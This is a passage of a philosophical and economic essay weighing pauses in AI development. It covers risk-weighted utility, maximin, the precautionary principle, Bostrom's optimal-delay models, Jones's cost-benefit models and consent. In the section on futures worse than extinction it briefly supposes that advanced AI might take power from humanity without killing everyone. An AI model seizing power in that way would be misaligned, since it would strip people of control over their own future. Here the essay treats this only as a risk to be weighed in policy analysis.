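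Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, that extinction is the worst outcome, with a value of 0, and that survival is worth *V*. With the same weighting, going ahead with AI is worth 0.9<sup>2</sup> × *V* = 0.81*V*. Raising the chance of survival by one in a million raises the weight on *V* by 1.8 in a million, so a small rise in the chance of survival counts 1.8 times as much as under expected value. The break-even stake of the ten-year pause falls from 62 billion lives to about 34 billion.

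Caution favours a pause here, but a factor of 1.8 matters little when estimates of the future's value differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. The advantage also disappears if most of the value of survival lies in an unlikely outcome. If survival has only a 1% chance of leading to a vast future, squaring the probabilities reduces the value that a small rise in the chance of survival gets from that future to about one fifty-sixth of what it would be under expected value reasoning.

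Even so, the formula never reduces a chance to zero. With the one-in-a-million pause and a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance that survival leads to 10<sup>52</sup> lives, the expected gain of 10<sup>28</sup> lives shrinks to about 18 billion, which is still more than the 620 million deaths. Someone who uses Buchak's formula and thinks value has no upper limit is therefore still a fanatic, though they need a larger payoff to accept a long shot.

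### Futures worse than extinction

Humanity might survive for a billion years in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small ruling group, which may be worse than extinction. Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse person who takes this possibility seriously should want to hasten human extinction.

Pettigrew's model has four possible futures, which he values in years of extremely happy life. The last column uses *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, which represents the attitude to risk of a birdwatcher who would choose seeing 35 species for certain over a 50% chance of seeing 100.

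| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value | Risk-weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Middling | about 99% | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10<sup>19</sup> | −10<sup>12</sup> | −1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

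Under expected value, the happy future outweighs the miserable one by 100 to 1. Risk weighting counts the miserable future one and a half times as much and the happy future about 1/300 as much, so the total is negative. Preventing extinction raises the probability of both futures by the same proportion, so by this measure it makes things worse overall. Pettigrew finds that this result holds for any baseline risk of extinction and for much larger or smaller changes in that risk.

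The result is more sensitive to the tiny probability of the happy future. If misery stays 100 times less likely than happiness, a person with this attitude prefers survival once the chance of the long happy future is above about one in 10,000. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, the threshold is about 1%, roughly the chance that Tarsney gives humanity of achieving most of its potential if it survives. The usual case for a pause applies above the threshold, but below it a pause that prevented extinction without improving the future would be harmful, and the one-year pause would do the most harm because it reduces the risk of extinction the most.

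Pettigrew considers other ways to escape the conclusion. One is that great art and science might make a happy future better without there being anything comparable to make a miserable one worse. For someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1.5</sup>, such goods would have to multiply the happy future's value by more than 2.5 to reverse the preference for extinction. A slightly more cautious person, with an exponent of 1.6, would still favour extinction even if the goods multiplied that value by eight. Pettigrew expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it, but takes no side.

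In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that someone who fears a miserable future should work to prevent that future directly, because replacing it with a happy one is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever our attitude to risk. They add that the realistic ways to hasten extinction, such as war, biological weapons or faster progress towards advanced AI, would also make lasting misery more likely. For instance, advanced AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

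This is a good reply. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup> and a 1% chance of a long happy future, a small cut in the chance of misery counts about 100 times as much as an equal rise in the chance of happiness. A very risk-averse person should therefore ask mainly whether a pause makes terrible futures less likely. A pause might do so by giving people time to learn how to keep control of AI, but a ban that entrenched an oppressive world government could make them more likely. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

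### Whose attitude to risk?

Pettigrew also argues that even people who are comfortable with risk should choose cautiously on behalf of others. In one example, a climber leads eight people roped together and must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the climber should turn back, because we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse people whom our choice could harm. Since most people are risk-averse, a government deciding about AI should be too.

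Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the climber's duty not to expose people to serious danger without their consent explains the case better. They also point out that large policies change who will be born, and that different people may have different attitudes to risk. A ten-year pause would surely change who is born. If the people born after a pause would have preferred the gamble, and those born without one would have preferred caution, either choice would produce people who would have favoured the other. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that no known method of combining people's attitudes both respects them in ordinary cases and works when the population can vary.

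Risk-weighted utility can also make it harder to justify waiting. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that will share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia (worth 100 each) and a 30% chance of dystopia (−100 each). With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, that gamble is worth −2 on a single planet, so a risk-averse humanity prefers to die out. If it waits, it has an even chance of gaining the technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Despite this added option, waiting lowers the value of the plan from −2 to −15.5, because it halves the chance of ending with a utopia, and squaring that chance cuts the utopia's weight to a quarter. A pause is supposed to give people time to develop better methods, so a supporter who relies on Buchak's formula can't assume that this time is valuable.

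### Fear of making no difference

When people say they are too risk-averse to work on extinction, they often mean that they do not want their effort to be wasted. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call this difference-making risk aversion in *On the desire to make a difference*. It concerns the difference your action makes compared with doing nothing, rather than how well the world goes. In one of their examples, Evie has $1,000 to donate. Giving it to reduce extinction risk has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of saving humanity, while giving it to a global health charity will probably do a modest amount of good. Evie chooses the health charity to avoid achieving nothing, even if the other gift has the higher expected value.

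We can apply Buchak's formula to the difference an action makes. A government that imposes a pause loses *C* lives and has a probability *r* of saving humanity, which means saving *V* lives. With squared probabilities, the pause is worthwhile if *r*<sup>2</sup> × *V* > *C*, so *V* must exceed *C* / *r*<sup>2</sup>. For the one-year pause, that threshold is 6.2 billion lives, so even a government that counted only the 8.2 billion people now alive could justify it.

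A campaigner who raises the chance of the same pause by one in a million reaches the opposite verdict. Counting only people now alive, the campaign saves about 758 lives in expectation. But its chance of saving humanity is one in ten million, and squaring that chance makes the benefit almost vanish. The small chance of causing 62 million deaths for nothing counts nearly double, so the campaigner values the campaign at about minus 112 lives. A society can therefore have good reason to pause even when no member, judging by the difference they make alone, has good reason to campaign for it.

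Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with wanting the world to go well. Suppose that a fair coin decides how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option B stochastically dominates option A, because it gives an even chance of 10 or 21 instead of 10 or 20. But option A adds 10 however the coin lands, while option B adds either 0 or 21. Someone who dislikes making no difference may therefore choose option A, although option B is better for the world.

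If everyone chooses this way, the result can be worse by everyone's own standards. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe action, which saves two lives but does a slight harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both take the risk, exactly one of them will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. If both play safe, they also save four lives but do two slight harms. Each still plays safe to avoid the risk of saving no one.

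They could avoid this by caring about the difference they make together. But then it is hard to see why they should count only two people's actions and not everyone's, and a person who counts everyone's is close to caring simply about how well the world goes.

The rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing, and *Better difference-making views* suggests not giving inaction a special status. If going ahead is the default, the rule favours the ten-year pause only once survival is worth 6.2 trillion lives. If pausing is the default, going ahead becomes the risky action, and the same weighting favours the pause once survival is worth about 31 billion lives. Going ahead may seem the natural default because companies are already building advanced AI, but a regulator deciding whether to license a new system could reasonably treat pausing as the default.

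### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin, the simplest worst-case rule, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows how extreme this is with a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, we choose the first even if the second has only a 1% chance of yielding 5.

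Maximin compares options only by their worst possible outcomes, so it can't choose between pausing AI and continuing if extinction is possible either way. It may seem suited to AI because it needs no probabilities, but this means it ignores any reduction in risk that leaves extinction possible, whether from 15% to 5% or by one in a million. A pause would have to rule out extinction from every cause, including war and disease, before maximin could favour it as a way to avoid extinction.

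We could break the tie by treating extinction after a pause as slightly less bad than extinction without one, because people would have lived a little longer. Maximin would then support delay no matter how many people died because of it or how little it reduced the risk. If we include futures worse than extinction, the tie returns, because lasting misery is possible with or without a pause.

Another rule, minimax regret, is to minimise the most we could lose by choosing wrongly. If going ahead leads to an extinction that a pause would have prevented, we lose *V* − *C*. If we pause when humanity would have survived anyway, we lose only *C*. The rule therefore favours all three pauses as long as survival is worth more than twice the cost of delay, which is true even if only people now alive count. It would favour the longer pauses just as strongly if they cut the risk by one in a trillion,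 so it is more extreme than fanaticism. But if there is any chance that the pause itself causes extinction, the rule favours going ahead, because the most we could lose by pausing is then *V*, slightly more than the *V* − *C* we could lose by going ahead.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is less precise but has far more influence on policy. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

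Under the Rio version, a lack of proof that AI is dangerous is not enough reason to oppose slowing it, but this doesn't establish that a ten-year pause is cost-effective. The Wingspread version would require AI companies to show that their systems are safe. But a pause that delayed cures could also threaten human health, so supporters of the pause would bear a burden of proof too.

Gardiner (2004), writing about climate change, makes the principle more precise by allowing maximin only under conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: we lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains we might give up, and face unacceptable outcomes if we choose differently. Gardiner's later version adds that the threats must be realistic. Rawls also required the cautious option's worst outcome to be acceptable.

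AI meets some of these conditions. Estimates of the risk vary so much that we might reasonably distrust them all, and extinction is certainly unacceptable. The threat is also realistic if we go by what many experts believe, though it is awkward to judge which threats are realistic while claiming to know nothing about their probabilities. Hopster thinks this puzzle can be solved.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Gardiner could argue that we care little about the gains from unrestricted emissions because stabilising the climate would cost about 2% of world production, but nobody could argue that we care little about up to 620 million lives. The condition is easier to accept for a short delay such as Anthropic's, or for a longer one if advanced AI would save few people at first.

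The worst outcome of a pause is also unacceptable, because a pause can fail to prevent extinction or backfire by letting less careful developers take the lead. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) make a similar objection about climate policy, where the precautions may carry catastrophic risks of their own. They conclude that we have to compare the risks on both sides. For AI, that comparison requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

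### How large a future each pause needs

The next table shows how many lives survival must be worth for a government to justify each pause, if extinction is the worst outcome, its risk is 10% and *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>.

| Rule | One-year pause | Ten-year pause | One-in-a-million pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 620 million | 62 billion | 620 trillion |
| Risk-weighted value of the world | 330 million | 34 billion | 340 trillion |
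| Risk-weighted difference, going ahead as default | 6.2 billion | 6.2 trillion | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Risk-weighted difference, pausing as default | 330 million | 31 billion | 310 trillion |
| Maximin | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The one-year pause passes every test that gives an answer, even if only people now alive count. The ten-year pause passes only if future generations count too, but a future of 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth would be more than enough in every row. If we count those lives, the one-in-a-million pause also passes when we apply risk aversion to the world as a whole, but it fails by a factor of 62,000 when the government is averse to making no difference and treats going ahead as the default.

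If lasting misery is a serious possibility, these thresholds are no longer enough for a risk-averse government to decide whether to pause. It would also need to know how each pause changes the chance of a terrible future, and the three examples specify only the chance of extinction.

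## The case from people alive today

If future generations count for nothing, a pause is worthwhile only if it saves more people alive today than die because of the delay. The one-year pause easily meets this standard, but the two longer pauses do not if earlier AI would have prevented most of the deaths during the delay.

### How much risk must a year of delay remove?

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If earlier AI would have prevented all of these deaths, a one-year delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many existing people as it loses, and a ten-year delay has to lower it by about 7.5 points. The ten-year pause lowers the risk by only one point, so it saves as many people as it loses if earlier AI would have prevented about 13% of the deaths during the delay.

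One objection is that humanity would probably go extinct if people kept following this rule. If they accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year for the sake of faster progress, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. At 0.75% a year, the chance would be 47%.

Defenders of the rule reply that it applies to a single launch, after which people would have much less reason to take such risks. The break-even risk equals the yearly death rate, because those are the deaths that a year's delay would allow. If advanced AI cut the death rate to 0.07% a year, delaying the next dangerous technology would allow less than a tenth as many deaths, and the acceptable risk would fall by the same factor. Someone who hopes to live for 1,000 years has good reason to refuse a 1% risk of death each year. This reply answers the objection if one successful launch ends most deaths. If people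 had to take a long series of risks and the cure they hoped for never came, the rule could still lead them to extinction.

### Launch now or never

A count of deaths gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. Bostrom's 2026 models count years of life instead. In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does.

Without superintelligence, Bostrom supposes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who always faced that risk would live for another 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

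(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or in other words when *x* < 97%.

Critics focused on this number. Bostrom replied in an online discussion that it only indicates when a launch would increase life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The number also has little bearing on the three example pauses, because the model compares launching with a permanent ban. Someone can think a 50% risk is better than never having superintelligence and still want to wait ten years for the risk to fall.

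### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. It uses these quantities:

- *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *g* is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) is the same rate in continuous form.
- *m*<sub>0</sub> is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
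- *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- *t* is the delay in years, and *t*\* is the delay that gives the highest life expectancy.

After *t* years of safety work, the risk has fallen to *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. A person's expected remaining years are those before the launch plus those after it, if the person lives to see the launch and the launch goes well:

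*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>) / *m*<sub>1</sub>.

This is highest when

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Suppose that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so *r* is about 0.105. With an initial risk of 20%, the expression comes to 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of about 0.7 years. The formula gives these delays for other cases:

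| Initial risk | 1% safety progress a year | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 0.6 years |
| 20% | none | none | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If any delay is worthwhile, it should end when the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). If the risk falls by a tenth of its level each year, that threshold is 18.6%. Starting from a 50% risk, someone would wait 9.4 years and then accept nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. Another year of work would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points, too little to offset the deaths of 2.5% of people during that year.

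The model leads to the same conclusions about the example pauses as the simple count of deaths. If the initial risk is 15%, an immediate launch gives the average person 1,190 more years in expectation. The one-year pause raises that to about 1,298, and the ten-year pause lowers it to about 947.

But the model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. A yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose this rate because it gives an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are young enough that they will probably die several decades from now. Using the actual rate of about 0.75% raises the best delay from 0.7 years to about 11, if the initial risk is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they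 aged. But the case for waiting only a few months at this level of risk still depends heavily on assuming a constant death rate, which Bostrom also does in most of the later models. At an initial risk of 5%, the best delay is zero with either death rate.

### Discounting and the value of extra years

Bostrom then varies how much future years are worth. With a 3% discount rate, each year of life counts for about 3% less than the year before. The distant centuries of a very long life then add little, so people have less reason to hurry. He also considers the case where life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which favours an earlier launch.

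A further variation makes each extra year of life worth less than the one before. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Bostrom represents this attitude by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics. The table shows the best delays with 10% yearly safety progress. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

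| Assumption | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | about 1 year | about 8.5 years |

At an initial risk of 5%, none of these changes makes delay worthwhile except the one in the last row, which justifies only a negligible wait. They matter much less than the initial risk and the rate of safety progress, which are also the quantities experts dispute most.

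A medical breakthrough could matter more. Bostrom considers a case where we become confident that a treatment developed without superintelligence will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. He calculates that a 50-year delay would then harm existing people no more than a ten-year delay would now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though he thinks it more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

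### Pausing late and testing

Safety work may go faster once researchers have the finished system. Bostrom therefore divides the time after that into stages: weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and then very little. Many of his scenarios therefore favour a pause of a few months to a few years just before deployment. The one-year pause would have to remove ten percentage points of risk, which is most plausible at this stage.

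Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead in this way. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The opportunity is small now because the leading companies are only a few months apart.

In another model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is. They start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and they run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing its test. Even such a crude test can be very informative. If the developers could run one at the start, a pass would lower their average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

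When tests are available, the best policy is to base the length of a pause on their results, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. For systems that start out fairly safe, this usually means launching within a year or two. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge would hold back a system that failed, which competition makes harder.

### The old, the young and the worse off

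The best delay for the average person can be wrong for nearly everyone, because people with less time left to live have more to lose by waiting. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with ten years left and almost 13 years for someone with 60. At an initial risk of 20%, it gives no delay for the first person and four years for the second.

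People who are poor or ill also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many moral theories give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this extra weight favours an earlier launch, partly because the sick and the old may not live until the odds of success improve. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries.

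This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. On one view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch could deprive them of a normal lifespan, so the best delay becomes significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks old age seems to add little because it now brings illness and loneliness, which advanced medicine might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

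Older people may also want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out, but that seems hasty. A grandparent who dies during a delay loses the chance of a much longer life. A grandchild who dies in a failed launch loses that chance too and may also lose a whole ordinary lifetime, and many grandparents would care more about the grandchild's loss.

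### The case for haste needs a large payoff too

Critics of a pause often say that its supporters let an enormous future outweigh everything else. The choice between launching now and never launching has the same structure, with a very long life in place of a very long future. If success gave each person a million years, the simplest model would favour launching at a risk of up to 99.996%. The acceptable risk approaches 100% as the promised lifespan grows, so reasoning this way with no limit on the value of a life is fanatical.

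The result is much less extreme if the payoff is smaller or future years are discounted. If superintelligence raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60, launching would beat a permanent ban only at risks below 33%. With the original 1,400 years and a 3% discount rate, the limit is about 44%.

A larger prize, however, has little effect on the best delay, because the prize is nearly the same whether people launch now or later. With 10% yearly progress and no discounting, even an infinitely valuable prize would justify an immediate launch only at risks below about 19%, hardly more than the 18.6% for a lifespan of 1,400 years. The choice then depends on whether a person is more likely to die while waiting or in a launch that goes wrong. These are ordinary probabilities, so the argument for a short delay over a long one is not fanatical.

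The argument still depends on the payoff being large compared with a normal life. If success would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay at an initial risk of 20% rises from 0.7 years to about 11. With the same 60-year payoff, the ten-year pause is nearly as good as an immediate launch. If it lowers the risk from 15% to 14%, the average person can expect 49 years, compared with 51 from launching immediately. So a critic who opposes the ten-year pause for the sake of existing people has to believe that advanced AI would add much more than a couple of decades to their lives.

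### When AI brings wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) considers AI that mainly makes people richer. It raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six times yearly consumption, so a 1% risk of death is as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people become richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

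How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility). If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, they should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption will have risen 55-fold and they will have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If every doubling adds half as much utility as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should never start under either assumption, because each year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while each year's growth adds only 10%.

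In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. A curvature of about 1 means each doubling adds roughly the same utility, and a curvature of 2 means each doubling adds half as much as the last.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
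| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Above a curvature of 1, the utility a person can get from a year of life is limited, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. The benefit of longer life is not limited in this way because it adds more years instead of making each year richer. This explains most of the difference between Jones's caution about wealth and Bostrom's much higher limits on acceptable risk. When the payoff is the same, the two agree closely. Doubling people's lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50% both in Bostrom's simplest model and in one of Jones's examples.

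Jones's second model also counts people born later, though at a discount. A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, favours caution if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because later generations would live longer too.

*The Economics of p(doom)* points out that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion, rather than the public, may make the decision to deploy AI. A curvature of 1 or less might then describe what happens, even if a higher curvature describes what most people want.

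Jones compares using AI with not using it, and notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to allow for pauses to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks, because a gamble is less attractive when people can take it later on better terms or prosper without it.

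### What governments should pay

A government that cares only about its present citizens may still have good reason to spend heavily on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on an average American life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual national income per person.

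In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income a year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of income to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its income to limit deaths from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

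These results support slowing AI only if the main cost of delay is money. The ten-year pause lowers each American's risk of death by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000, or about 12% of average income in each of the ten years. If the pause reduced incomes by less than that and caused no deaths, it would be worthwhile. Once we count deaths from delay, spending looks better than waiting. The spending in Jones's main example lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. A delay that lowered it by the same amount might kill more people alive today than it saved if it lasted longer than about five months.

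In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley defend ordinary cost-benefit analysis as the right basis for government policy on catastrophes. They argue that the longtermist case "overshoots" because it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. The one-in-a-million pause is a clear example of the kind of policy they oppose. Most voters care only somewhat about whether future generations exist, so a democratic government could not adopt such a policy.

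Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do far more than they do now. They combine Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years, 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, with a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more. Spread evenly over the century, this gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Many precautions are cheap compared with a danger of that size. Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy based on these costs and benefits would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

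That may be true of better laboratories and vaccines, but not of long pauses. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI works out to about one percentage point per decade. Even if a ten-year pause removed all of that risk, it would save about as many existing people as the ten-year pause in the examples, and could lose several times that number. A longtermist who values survival at 10<sup>16</sup> lives would accept that pause, but a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it unless earlier AI would have saved few people.

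### Is it enough to count existing people's years?

The strongest criticism of Bostrom's paper is that it considers only people alive today, which Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds strange from a founder of longtermism. Bostrom says he leaves the impersonal view for future work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer objections to conclusions Häggström considers reckless by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, since policymakers may take it literally. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

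Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When critics raised similar complaints online, he replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He had planned to include the impersonal view but left it out because the paper was already long. He added that his earlier papers had examined the impersonal view in the same one-sided way, and that this view is even further from how governments make decisions.

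This is a fair defence of the method but a less convincing one of the paper's presentation. Bostrom concludes without qualification that surgery for a fatal condition is the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, which is true only if nothing matters except the people alive today.

Häggström's other main objection is that existing people want more than long, pleasant lives. Many want their descendants to flourish and humanity to continue. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked to accept even a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for a 1,000-year lifespan. He has no survey to support this, and Bostrom can point out that governments spend far more on present comforts than on protecting distant generations. But a person can care much less about future people than about present ones and still think extinction much worse than eight billion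 separate deaths.

Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His simplest model therefore treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Critics replied that the second launch would be monstrous and that the first is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the second produces extremely unequal outcomes, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. Jones acknowledges that his models also equate the two kinds of risk, and that many people's instincts would lead to more caution.

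Even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the best delay considerably. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 50% and 10% yearly safety progress, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

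## Consent, fairness and keeping options open

Bostrom's analogy with risky surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen their life. If the same rule applies to AI, a company has no right to put everyone at risk without asking, however much the average person stands to gain. This objection does not depend on future generations or on adding up everyone's gains and losses. The same is true of the demand that a policy be fair to each person, and of the value of waiting before a step that nobody can undo.

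### A gamble without permission

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 134,000 people have now signed. The House of Lords debated a moratorium early in 2026 (Rost, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, 2026).

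Only the second condition, public acceptance, is about consent. Either condition can be met without the other, since the public might refuse a system that scientists agree is safe, or welcome one that scientists think could kill people.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also reports the institute's poll of Americans. 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because someone who rejects unregulated development may want only modest rules. The poll also covered only one country, and the institute campaigns for the prohibition. Still, AI companies can hardly claim that the public has agreed to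 the risk.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks the passengers whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. AI companies are taking a far bigger gamble without asking the people they put at risk, and Amodei put that risk at 10 to 25% in 2023. The possible benefits of AI are also far greater than saving five minutes, but passengers are entitled to refuse even when the driver has excellent reasons to hurry. Häggström now considers the appeal to distant generations an impractical detour, since AI might kill everyone alive today by 2030.

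### Risks that nobody agrees to

People impose small risks on each other all the time. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how probable a violation of someone's rights must be before risking it is itself a violation. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive through a town without the permission of everyone who lives there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that giving each person a veto over such risks would make social life impossible.

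One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore risks below some limit. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* reports that the most commonly proposed limits for deadly risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that few are above one in 10,000. These limits describe what people accept, which may differ from what they should accept. But the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is far above all of them.

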